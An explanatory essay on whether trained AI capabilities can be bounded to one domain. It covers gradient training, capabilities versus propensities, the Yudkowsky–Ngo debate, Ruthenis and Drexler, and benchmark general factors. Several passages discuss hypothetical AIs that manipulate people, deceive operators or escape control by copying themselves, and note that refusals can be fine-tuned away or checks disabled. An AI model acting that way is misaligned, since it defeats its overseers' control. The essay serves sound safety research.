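# Can the capabilities of a trained AI be kept to one domain?

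## How trained systems differ from designed ones, and what bounding a capability means

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can have billions or trillions of these numbers. Their values determine whether the model produces gibberish or fluent prose, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the values until the network does well on examples. The trained network can often do more than the task it was trained on. A model trained only to predict the next word of a text can also write essays, work through mathematics problems and perhaps play a little chess.

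That breadth is useful, but developers and regulators often want one ability without related ones. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models aims for companies to reduce biosecurity risks without losing beneficial biomedical capabilities. It acknowledges that this takes more technical effort than less precise methods.

Predicting people and manipulating them both raise the question of whether a capability can be kept to one domain. A system that forecasts what a person will do next may develop machinery for working through that person's goals and options. Could that machinery serve prediction only, so that the system never makes plans of its own? Similarly, could an AI that is good at getting people to do things remain unaware that escaping its operators' control, for instance by copying itself to a computer they do not run, would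 help it reach its goals? The European code lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks that companies must always assess, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Listing them separately does not show that an AI can be good at manipulation without recognising that escape would be useful.

### Designed programs and trained networks

Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, is an example of a designed system. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss it in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the full meaning of every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what changing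 it would do. An engineer who wanted Deep Blue never to castle would have known where in the program to look. Its builders also didn't have to confine it to chess, because they had put nothing else in.

Meta made its language model Llama 3.1 405B differently. *A Full Description of an LLM*, by Soares and Yudkowsky, describes the model part by part. Before training, Meta's engineers fixed its structure: a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words and fragments of words), a list of 16,384 numbers for each token, and 126 layers of arithmetic that those lists pass through. The structure had room for 405 billion weights, which began as random numbers.

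Gradient training came next, which repeats one small step many times. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, say a thousand tokens. At each position, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program checks which token did come next and computes the error from its probability *p* as *L* = −log *p*. If the network gave the right token a probability of 2 per cent, the error is 3.9; at 3 per cent, it is 3.5. The program then calculates, for each weight *w*, the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the error would change if that weight grew slightly. It moves every weight a little way against its slope, in the simplest version by the rule *w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. Then it takes the next stretch of text. Llama's training ran through 15.6 trillion tokens and took roughly 38 septillion computations (38 followed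 by 24 zeros).

The developers choose the structure, the training text, the error formula and the step size. Some of these choices rest on trial and error. Llama, for example, uses a component called SwiGLU because it worked better than the alternatives in tests, and SwiGLU's inventors wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." The developers do not choose the value of any weight or what the weights compute together. To predict text well, a network has to distinguish "right" as a direction from "right" as in a right answer, and training may produce a computation that no programmer wrote, which checks the neighbouring words for clues. Such a computation is a learned mechanism, or informally a "gear".

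The training step doesn't take subject matter into account, so if one weight helps with both medical reports and detective novels, the step adjusts it to suit both. In Llama, almost every weight outside the token dictionary takes part in processing every token, while newer large models tend to use only a quarter or an eighth of their weights at a time. The engineers therefore never set aside a group of weights for medicine that they could later switch off. Experiments are needed to find out whether training sometimes produces such a group by itself.

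All this describes pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it on good answers written by people. They also have people compare pairs of answers, train a second program to predict those preferences, and use it to reinforce the answers people would like. For newer reasoning models, they also reinforce long chains of reasoning that end in a correct solution. All of these stages change the model's weights in small steps, while a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation, leaves the weights unchanged.

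### What "grown, not crafted" claims

Soares and Yudkowsky describe systems made this way as "grown, not crafted", the title of their second chapter. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the phrase in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said that people write and roughly understand the process that shapes the network, but do not understand the network it produces. When an AI tries to escape during a laboratory test, nobody can find a line of code that sets escaping to "true" and change it to "false".

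People can accept this without sharing the book's conclusions. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei says developers set the high-level conditions, as they would for a plant or a bacterial colony, but cannot predict the exact structure that emerges.

The phrase does not mean that AI researchers are ignorant of their trade. In *Why does gradient descent matter?* Soares and Yudkowsky grant that experts may know a great deal about the growing process, and they suggest that much of the disagreement comes from engineers hearing "nobody understands what goes on inside an AI" as an insult to that knowledge. Their *Resources for Chapter 2* also grants that AIs are code running on computers. The ignorance need not be permanent either, as Soares told Greenberg that people could in theory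 understand an AI's workings thoroughly and then build a better-arranged one.

Researchers have already managed small pieces of that. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce examined a small version of Llama as it made this mistake and found strong activity in places that usually respond to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a list of dates or verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration and added that the same repair in a five-line program would have been trivial. The example also matters for bounding a capability, because machinery suited to one subject was affecting answers in another, and the researchers were able to find it and turn it down.

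In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Soares and Yudkowsky compare the developers' role to that of natural selection. They argue that training favors whatever mechanisms most easily improve the score, whether or not the programmers had them in mind. Naomi Saphra, who studies the insides of language models at Harvard, also draws on evolution. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the standard form of gradient training. The comparison captures the lack of foresight in each training step, but it understates the control of developers, who, unlike natural selection, can decide in advance which subjects the training data covers.

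Training a system also does not necessarily make it broad. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, was a trained network too, and it played only Go. So even though developers do not design a trained system's mechanisms, those mechanisms may or may not stay within one domain. Settling the question requires defining what staying within a domain means.

### Capability, disposition and domain

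A domain is a set of tasks grouped by subject or purpose, such as chess, medicine or predicting text. A capability is something a system can do when someone seriously tries to get it to. A disposition is what the system tends to do unprompted, which can be much less than it is able to do.

Soares gave Greenberg an example of the gap between what chatbots are capable of and what they are disposed to do. If asked whether it should tell a person with signs of psychosis to get some sleep or tell them that they are the chosen one, a chatbot will pick sleep. Yet in long conversations with such people, chatbots have encouraged their delusions.

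Researchers who measure dispositions usually call them propensities, and they model them differently from capabilities. The standard formula for a capability gives the chance of success on a task as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the system's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the sharpness of the transition and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this formula, more ability never lowers the chance of success. But a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply two such curves, so that success is likely only when the propensity falls inside a band. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an overcautious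 one takes the certain $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. If the upper edge of the band goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capabilities.

In tests on six families of language models, researchers used prompts to push each model's tendencies up or down a scale. The shifts were measurable, and capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided scales for 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism. A few lines of instruction can change a model's disposition without changing its weights, but they don't always succeed. Soares recalled that when a version of ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI told it in the system prompt to stop, and that this largely failed.

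A system's dispositions make it harder to find out what the system cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A good performance proves competence, but a poor one may only mean that the system was not inclined to try or that the tester asked badly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that many existing tests mix up tendency, ability and refusal. They wrote questions so easy that lack of ability could not be the obstacle. A test of whether a capability is bounded has to rule out reluctance instead, by pushing the system so hard that unwillingness could not explain a failure.

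### A working definition

These distinctions allow a definition that an experiment can check:

> A system is bounded to domain D, at a given budget, if no prompting or further training within that budget raises its performance outside D above a stated reference level.

Let *R*(*M*, *B*) be the set of systems that someone can make from system *M* by spending at most *B* on prompts, tools and training. Let *P*(*M*′, *t*) be the performance of system *M*′ on task *t*, and let *r*(*t*) be the reference level for that task. Then *M* is bounded to domain D at budget *B* if *P*(*M*′, *t*) ≤ *r*(*t*) for every *M*′ in *R*(*M*, *B*) and every task *t* outside D.

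The definition would be useless without a budget, since anyone with enough data and computing power can retrain a network to do almost anything. The European code, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), already requires companies that sign it to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match the means of likely misusers. Examples include better prompts, added tools, more computing time per answer and fine-tuning (a short round of further training). The right budget also depends on access. A customer using a model through a website can usually do little more than write prompts, while anyone can download Llama's weights and train them further.

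The reference level matters as much. It could be random guessing, which scores 25 per cent on a test with four options per question. A more informative level is the score an untrained network would reach if trained with the same budget, because anything above that must come from what the system had already learned.

The definition also depends on the best result anyone can get, which makes it stricter than some others. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. An average is a sensible way to describe a model's usual abilities, but it is too lenient for a boundary, since a determined person needs only one prompt that works. Rare successes count for the same reason. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks, under a fixed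 computing budget, into those a model has practically no chance of solving, those it solves reliably, and an unstable region in between. Even if the success rate on a task in that middle region is only 1 per cent, three hundred independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, which is enough for someone who can recognise a right answer.

No tester can try every prompt or every task outside a domain, so a cleverer attempt could always disprove a claim that a system is bounded. In practice, people name the few areas they worry about and test those.

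### Three ways to bound a capability

A system's capabilities can stay within one domain for three reasons. The system may never have learned anything outside it. It may have learned more, but in a form that lets developers remove the extra learning or isolate it in a part of the network that they can leave out. Or it may have learned more but not use it.

Stockfish, a chess engine, is the clearest case of a system that never learned anything outside its domain. Soares and Yudkowsky write in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that it steers chessboards better than any individual human. It takes in positions and outputs moves, so no prompt will get a medical diagnosis from it. One could rebuild it and train it on medical records, but its chess ability would contribute next to nothing, and training an untrained network to the same level of medical skill would cost about the same.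 By that comparison, Stockfish is bounded to chess at practically any budget.

Researchers have pretrained a language model without medical texts. Such a model has not learned medicine either, and rewording a question will not bring out knowledge it lacks. But it can read a chapter on kidney disease that someone pastes into the prompt, or be fine-tuned on medical papers. It will probably learn faster than an untrained network would, because it already knows English and some statistics. Its medical capability can therefore stay bounded when someone has a small budget for teaching it, but not when they have a larger one.

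Developers might instead train on everything and remove the medical knowledge afterwards. If the removal works, the model should behave like the one that never read the texts, and should need about as much training to learn medicine. If it relearns medicine from a handful of examples, the developers had only hidden the knowledge. In principle, isolation separates the capability more cleanly. Developers can remove the medical part from one copy, which then lacks the capability, and keep a full copy for hospitals.

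To a casual user, a chatbot that declines medical questions looks much the same as a model trained without medical texts. But the chatbot was trained on those texts, and post-training or a system prompt then made it decline. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would class its medical knowledge as latent, meaning that prompting or steering can draw it out, whereas the other model would need explicit training. The chatbot meets the definition against a user who types one question and gives up, but not once somebody finds the right wording or fine-tunes the refusal away.

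The same ambiguity applies to manipulation and escape. An AI that never mentions escape may lack the idea, or it may have the idea but no inclination to act on it, and the two cases look the same in ordinary conversation.

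## The argument that general reasoning cannot be kept to one domain

Some researchers doubt that a very capable AI could lack the idea of escape. They expect the same reasoning that makes an AI good at difficult work to let it deceive people or escape its operators. Yudkowsky put this case to Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, in a written conversation in September 2021 about whether an AI could do valuable scientific work without also becoming able to take over the world. Yudkowsky wrote that people ask why nobody just builds an AI that does X but not Y because they don't realise what X and Y have in common.

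Thane Ruthenis (2023) defends a stricter version of the argument in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. Alignment is the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, and Ruthenis thinks developers cannot avoid that work by leaving out dangerous abilities. He groups himself with Yudkowsky and Soares but says that the post does not represent their views and that they disagree with some of his framing.

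Neither text sets the argument out in steps. Put together from both, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some tasks are so hard that a system can do them only with methods that also work on unfamiliar problems.
2. Training tends to find methods that serve many tasks before it finds a separate method for each.
3. Such methods work on anything the system can represent, whatever the subject.
4. Therefore, a system that can do the hard task can also do the unwanted ones.

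The argument concludes that the system would be able to do the unwanted task, not that it would be inclined to. This conclusion requires another premise, that the hard task itself leads the system to represent whatever the unwanted task involves. A system with no representation of people, for example, could not deceive them, however well it reasoned.

Yudkowsky claims less than Ruthenis does. He told Ngo that very little is impossible among all the minds that could be built, and that he was concerned with what present methods would produce first. Ruthenis calls an AI with superhuman ability in only one safe field an "incoherent design specification".

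### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars well but could not drive blue ones after a few alterations, which he wrote would be very hard. Ruthenis applies the comparison to an AI that can engineer nanotechnology but cannot deceive or plot, and considers such an AI just as impossible.

The comparison works because steering doesn't depend on color. At low speed, a car's front wheels must turn by roughly arctan(*L*/*R*) to follow a bend, where *L* is the distance between the axles and *R* is the radius of the bend. If the axles are 2.7 metres apart and the radius is 50 metres, the angle is about 3 degrees. A network that practises only on red cars has to learn something equivalent to this formula, along with ways to judge distances and brake in time, and all of it will also work in a blue car.

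Developers who want the system never to drive blue cars therefore have to add something, such as a check that detects blue paint and blocks the controls. The check doesn't remove the system's ability to drive, so anyone who disables it, or gets past it by painting a blue car red, can still have the system drive the car. Yudkowsky accepted that developers could try to make a system refuse to drive blue cars, but he denied that they could make it unable to drive them just by leaving blue cars out of its training.

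A real network trained only in red cars might swerve in a blue one, because it might have learned to use the red bonnet in its camera view as a landmark. Some practice in blue cars should fix that quickly, because the network already has most of the skills it needs. This suggests a way to measure how close two tasks are. Let *C*(*U*) be the amount of training an untrained network needs to reach a given level of skill at an unwanted task *U*. Let *C*(*U* | *W*) be the amount needed when training starts from a system that can already do the wanted task *W*. The ratio *C*(*U* | *W*)/*C*(*U*) is close to 0 when *W* is driving red cars and *U* is driving blue ones, and close to 1 when the starting system is Stockfish and *U* is medicine.

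Skill at engineering would carry over to deception only if engineering already uses nearly all the abilities that deception needs. To deceive someone, a system has to model what that person believes, predict how a statement would change the belief, and choose what to say for that effect. A program that calculates the thickness of steel beams does none of this, but a system that runs a whole engineering project does much more of it, since it has to find out what the client means, explain the design to the people who must approve it, and anticipate their objections. Such a system may need few further abilities to mislead them.

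Yudkowsky ranked scientific work in a similar way. He thought proving theorems was the least worrying, because a computer can check a proof and the theorem need not describe anything on Earth. Analysing data from a particle collider that the AI neither built nor ran would be more dangerous, but perhaps less so than active science. In active science, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to tell them apart, and people often have to understand and judge the results.

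He also considered whether anyone could build an AI that is good only at designing nanosystems, and not superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. "Perhaps, but not by default," he answered, adding that he didn't know how. Similarly, he told Ngo that somebody could in principle build a driver of red cars that could not drive blue ones at all, but the first driver of red cars that gradient training found would probably drive blue ones too.

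### Do hard tasks need general methods?

Narrow programs have often done tasks that people expected to require general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997. Ngo starts from this pattern in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), where he says that AIs have met several of the field's grand challenges while being far less general than people had expected. Another example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky had long expected superintelligent AI to solve that problem, but he acknowledged that he could not have predicted that a system below human generality would do so in 2021.

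The usual reply is that such tools lack open-ended planning. A chess engine plans in a sense, since it searches through moves and replies for a line that wins. But programmers gave it the rules and the definition of winning, and nothing outside the board can affect the game. Someone who runs a company or a research program first has to work out which facts matter. In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky allowed that even some very difficult mathematics might be like chess in this respect. He thought a "shallow mind" might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by memorising a vast number of proof patterns through practice against itself and then searching very deeply. He was not sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

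This reply makes the premise hard to test. Whenever a narrow tool does something that seemed to need general reasoning, a defender can remove that task from the list of hard ones. The premise yields a prediction only if the list is fixed beforehand. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to a prediction that could fail. Ngo argued that people of low intelligence and people like Einstein have brains of much the same design, so if narrow AI could do research better than people of low intelligence, it would be strange for its limit to fall in the small gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that narrow AI would reach its limit below the whole human range. Ngo called that a strong prediction, but they had trouble agreeing on a test, partly because Yudkowsky did not trust academic reviewers to recognise real science.

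K. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most developed case for narrow tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent that does everything. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. Knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry would improve its translations, but plans for next week would not. Drexler adds that strong optimisation for such a task constrains the system, because if developers reward both quality and efficiency, any computation it uses for something else counts against it.

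Drexler extends this to engineering design, which looks much more like planning. One component would talk with the client, and another would turn the client's wishes into technical specifications. The core would generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the client's objectives and a set of constraints, some of them tacit. He notes that human engineers already divide the work in about this way. Drexler also wants models of what people approve and disapprove of to help with oversight, so knowledge of people would not be confined to the component that talks with the client. He argues that an adviser that pursues a result has a reason to manipulate the client into accepting its plan. Developers can instead score a plan by its expected value if the client followed it. That score doesn't depend on how likely the client is to follow the plan, so manipulating the client wouldn't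 raise it.

These designs give good reason to think that a system can do demanding work without needing plans of its own, but weaker reason to think that its capabilities can be bounded. A translator with deep knowledge of psychology already has some of what a manipulator needs, and someone with access to its weights could train it further for that purpose. Drexler himself claims that a system's task can be bounded without bounding its knowledge. In his plan, the services are also general when taken together, so any limit on capability would apply only to the individual components, and someone who can combine them may get past it.

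Four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (Drexler, 2023) compared the proposal with what had happened. Drexler had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but one general technology, the large language model, was translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He still thought his framework fitted reality quite well, since companies adapt general models to particular roles. But he conceded that language models showed how a single system could perform a broad range of functions, and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought. This suggests that training one broad system was cheaper than building a separate system for each service, and that commercial developers will tend to choose the cheaper option. It does not prove that translation or coding requires a general method.

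Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would not call it literally impossible to build a narrow AI for a hard science. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes a hypothetical project in which a weak AI reads medical papers and extracts only the medical facts into a special-purpose language, from which developers could grow a new AI. The best MIRI could hope for was a project of this kind that would be "merely extremely dangerous".

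### What evolution suggests about shared methods

A hard problem usually breaks down into many smaller ones. Yudkowsky expected that a search through possible networks would find one set of overlapping patterns that handles them all before it found a separate solution for each. This is plausible, but gradient training doesn't directly optimise for compact solutions, and a network with hundreds of billions of weights has room for many separate tricks. Yudkowsky himself described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a mass of interacting, memorised shallow patterns.

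He drew support from human evolution. In his examples, our ancestors left more children by chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the genes that spread this way also let humans develop mathematics and nuclear power. He pointed out that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". He suggested that this generality might have come from outwitting rivals, which requires a model of how other people think. A creature can turn that model on itself to think about its own thinking, which lets it apply its mind to much more.

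Ngo raised a difference between evolution and training that he called the genomic bottleneck. Parents cannot pass on what they know through their genes, so every child has to learn about the world again, and natural selection favored a general ability to learn. Gradient training stores knowledge directly in the weights, which developers can copy whole. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck helped make humans general. If so, an AI can become very good at something under less pressure toward generality than our ancestors faced.

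Ngo also suggested comparing how much extra reward an AI that designs nanosystems would get from starting to model humans with how much it would get from improving at its job. Yudkowsky replied that humans didn't develop nuclear power this way, since nobody's ancestors gained anything from power plants. His reply shows that an ability can come along with others that selection favors. But in his own account of evolution, selection favored modelling and outwitting other people, among other abilities, and mathematics came along with them. A narrow engineering AI would become a worry if the reverse happened and technical skill brought with it an ability to manipulate people, and human evolution provides no example of that. The issue hardly arises for a language model, because predicting human writing rewards some modelling of people from the start.

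Most species developed differently from ours. Beavers build dams without becoming general engineers, and Yudkowsky remarked that no animal ever evolved to smelt iron for its claws, though that might have been useful. He was illustrating how much specialised minds miss, but the same fact shows that selection for survival normally produces specialists. Only one lineage out of millions went on to prove theorems. It shows that methods that work across domains can emerge from narrow pressures, but not that they usually do.

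Even human minds are not fully general. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception relies on specialised systems that are "informationally encapsulated", meaning that they cannot use the rest of what the person knows. His standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length with arrowheads that point inward on one and outward on the other. Someone who knows that the lines are equal still sees one as longer.

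Face recognition is a common candidate for a specialised faculty. *Prosopagnosia: A Face-Specific Disorder* (1993), by Jane McNeil and Elizabeth Warrington, describes a man who could no longer recognise people by their faces after a stroke, but who took up farming and learned to tell his sheep apart. *What Is Special about Face Recognition?* (1997), by Morris Moscovitch and colleagues, reports the opposite pattern in a man with a head injury, who had great trouble recognising objects by sight but was normal with faces. Damage can apparently remove either ability and leave the other, which is the result one would want when removing a single capability from an AI. Some psychologists dispute that the faculty is specific to faces. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues found in 2000 that the brain area most associated with faces also responds to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts, so it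 may serve any category whose members a person has learned to tell apart in fine detail.

Ngo raised a bias opposite to the one Yudkowsky was warning about. When people don't know how abilities work, they tend to lump together those that happen to occur together in humans. Yudkowsky accepted the general point about faculties like sight and hearing. He agreed that someone who knew nothing of the visual and auditory cortex would be too ready to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

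Fodor, however, limited encapsulation to perception and language. He held that deciding what to believe or do can draw on anything a person knows. Someone planning a bridge, for example, may unexpectedly find a use for a fact about botany or the mayor. If trained networks resemble minds in this respect, developers might be able to isolate the recognition of faces or protein shapes, but planning would be the hardest capability to confine.

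Ngo proposed that gaps in training could also limit an AI. An AI that trains on experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of its purpose after a week or a month, because it never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky mentioned a language model called Transformer-XL, which, as he recalled, trained on about 380 tokens at a time and later worked with about 4,000. The tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo. He said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little, though he expected it to happen eventually. Both think the ability extends beyond the conditions of training, but they disagree about how far.

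### Being able to apply a method and applying it

A system may have a method that would work on a subject but never use it there. Yudkowsky himself wrote that one can build an AI that only ever drives red cars and never needs to drive a blue one along the way. But if it ever happened to think about driving blue cars, he wrote, it would be very close to being able to. Ngo's idea of a planner that solves only hypothetical problems also depends on the difference between having an ability and using it.

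The gap does not help against someone who is trying to draw the ability out, but it matters more for accidents. If developers are worried about what an AI will do during ordinary work, an AI that never applies its general method to escaping is much better than one that often does, though they would then be relying on the system's disposition.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, describes a system that could be safer than this. She imagines a household robot that consists of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", arranged so that the house reliably ends up tidy. Because the robot would not be looking for ways to tidy the house, we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ones or to cope well in circumstances that its reflexes don't cover. It also has no general method that someone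 could redirect. Grace suspects that much commercially useful work could go to systems closer to this robot than to relentless pursuers of a goal, since customers often prefer predictable behavior. However, her robot is a counterexample to the argument only for work that reflexes can handle, and a defender of the argument would expect the hardest research to require more than reflexes.

The words "anything the system can represent" also allow for ignorance. Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from competence, which results from learning. He writes that a fully general learning method makes any particular skill possible, but limits on time, information and computing power prevent any system from acquiring them all. An AI could be brilliant at persuasion and still have no plan to copy itself to another computer, because it does not know that it is a program, that it runs on a machine,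 or that somebody could switch the machine off. But an AI that reads well can learn such facts from a paragraph in its prompt, so its ignorance limits the capability only while nobody supplies them and it cannot find them itself.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

Ruthenis rules out most of these intermediate cases by claiming that general intelligence is either present or absent. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation a computer could in principle carry out. A set of rules for handling data either has this ability or lacks it, and one that nearly has it is still fundamentally weaker. He thinks humans crossed a similar threshold. They can represent any system that mathematics can describe, with pen and paper if necessary, and they can form new concepts when the old ones fail.

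Ruthenis argues that general intelligence cannot specialise. Inventing a new field of mathematics means learning to handle objects unlike any seen before, and any system that can do that also has the machinery to invent deception. An AI without that machinery would be safe but, in his words, "not much use". Ruthenis also concludes that developers could not make an AI that has it safe by deleting whatever part handles deception, because a system that creates new ways of thinking as it needs them would work around the gap.

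The comparison with computers supports his argument less than it seems to. Turing-completeness describes what a system could do with unlimited time and memory. Rule 110, for example, is Turing-complete, though it is only a row of black and white cells in which each cell changes color according to its own color and those of its two neighbors. In principle it could run Stockfish, but far too slowly to be useful. Two Turing-complete systems can therefore differ enormously in what they can do with limited time and memory, and those limits are part of what it means for a capability to be bounded. The first reader to comment on the post used Rule 110 to make a different point, that if thinking has a threshold like Turing-completeness, it may be so low that simple neural networks had already crossed it by 1995.

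The commenter also doubted that any such threshold remained to be crossed, because logic, strategy games, language and art had each seemed to require a core of generality until engineers found they could break them into parts. Ruthenis answered that if there were no true generality, he would expect animals to think in ways people could not follow, yet a human can work out why any animal does what it does. Even if that is right, it shows that humans are very general but not that they became so in a single step.

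Ruthenis's own account of language models suggests a more gradual picture. A language model told that "vulpnftj = -1" and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, although it has surely never met that variable before. Ruthenis explained this by a tree of ready-made procedures with blanks to fill in, from "learn the name of a variable" at the bottom up to "do mathematical reasoning". Such a tree can grow one branch at a time. He thought the system could not make new procedures for itself. He granted that, in the limit, a tall enough tree would amount to full general intelligence, but thought this might be a ruinously inefficient way to get there.

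Ruthenis also pointed out in 2023 that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs. They have since settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Either these models are still below his threshold, in which case original work does not require crossing it, or they have crossed it without the sudden leap in ability that he feared. He allowed for a "weak" general intelligence, in which the general part exists but has few resources and seldom controls what the system does. That could describe today's models, but it also brings back differences of degree, since a weak general part could be better at some subjects than at others.

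A footnote in his post makes a further concession. He imagines one general AI that can rewrite its own thinking, and a second that watches it and deletes the ability to program perfectly in Python whenever the first develops it. The pair would be less general than the first AI alone, even though the first AI's reasoning has no flaw. The limit again comes from an outside check, this time by an overseer clever enough to keep up with the AI it watches. This could work for as long as the overseer remained competent and willing, so developers would still have to find a way to trust the overseer.

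If generality is a matter of degree, the argument no longer shows that confinement is impossible, but it still gives good reason to think that the more general the methods a system uses for its wanted task, the less further training or prompting it will need for an unwanted one. Improvement at hard tasks would lower the ratio *C*(*U* | *W*)/*C*(*U*) for more and more pairs of tasks, bringing them closer to the example of the red and blue cars. Developers could still benefit from deleting an ability if rebuilding it took longer than their opponents, or the system itself, had available.

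The effort needed to draw out a capability could also fall suddenly. In their later conversation, Yudkowsky told Ngo that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as gradual changes, and that people who do not know the details tend to imagine one smooth curve. Ngo expected fewer jumps in AI's effects on the world, because humans would fill in for what the systems could not yet do. That might smooth AI's economic impact, but it would not stop a particular ability from appearing suddenly inside a network. A capability that took a lot of effort to draw out of one model could therefore take little effort to draw out of its successor, so developers would have to measure that effort again for each new model.

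## How far training in one domain changes behaviour in others

If hard tasks use methods that work in every subject, a model that practises one subject should get better at others. Researchers can check this by training a model on a single subject and testing it on the rest. Skills can transfer, as when practice at mathematics makes a model better at programming, and so can dispositions. A model that learns to write unsafe programs may begin to give users cruel advice, which it could already write but almost never did. Much of the debate about skill, though, starts from comparisons of test scores across many models.

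### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained this. A general factor is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

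The invented scores below show how such a factor can arise among language models.

| Model | Generation | Mathematics | Programming | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | older | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | older | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | older | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| D | older | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| E | newer | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| F | newer | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| G | newer | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| H | newer | 60 | 60 | 80 |

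Every pair of tests in the table has a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When *K* tests all correlate at the same value *r*, the general factor accounts for a share (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variation. For the three tests here, that is (1 + 2 × 0.8)/3, or 87 per cent, so one number per model summarises the table well.

Among the four older models, however, scores in mathematics do not predict scores in programming. One of the two models that are good at mathematics is also good at programming, and so is one of the two that are bad at mathematics. The correlation within each generation is exactly zero. The factor exists only because the newer models are better at everything, which could happen even if each subject relied on separate mechanisms, since larger models usually train on more mathematics, code and medical text at once. The factor therefore does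 not show that removing one ability would weaken the others.

Krakauer distinguishes the correlation between AI models' scores on different tests from the claim that a single capacity causes it, and lists other reasons why the scores may correlate. Models train on overlapping collections of internet text, later models are designed to improve on earlier ones, and developers work towards known tests. A shared mechanism could also exist without producing a correlation, because if every model had it to the same degree, it would create no differences between their scores. Scores from many models cannot show whether a developer could remove one ability from a single model and leave the others in place.

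### How much one factor explains across AI benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had 96 configurations (a model at one setting of reasoning effort) with scores on all twelve benchmarks, which included science questions, programming and paid professional work. The strongest component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in these scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

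The share of variation that the first component captures depends on which tests and models are included. It is only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a larger collection with more gaps, where Epoch AI had to estimate the missing scores. A separate Epoch AI analysis found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, so sharing a subject raises the correlation surprisingly little. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures, because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

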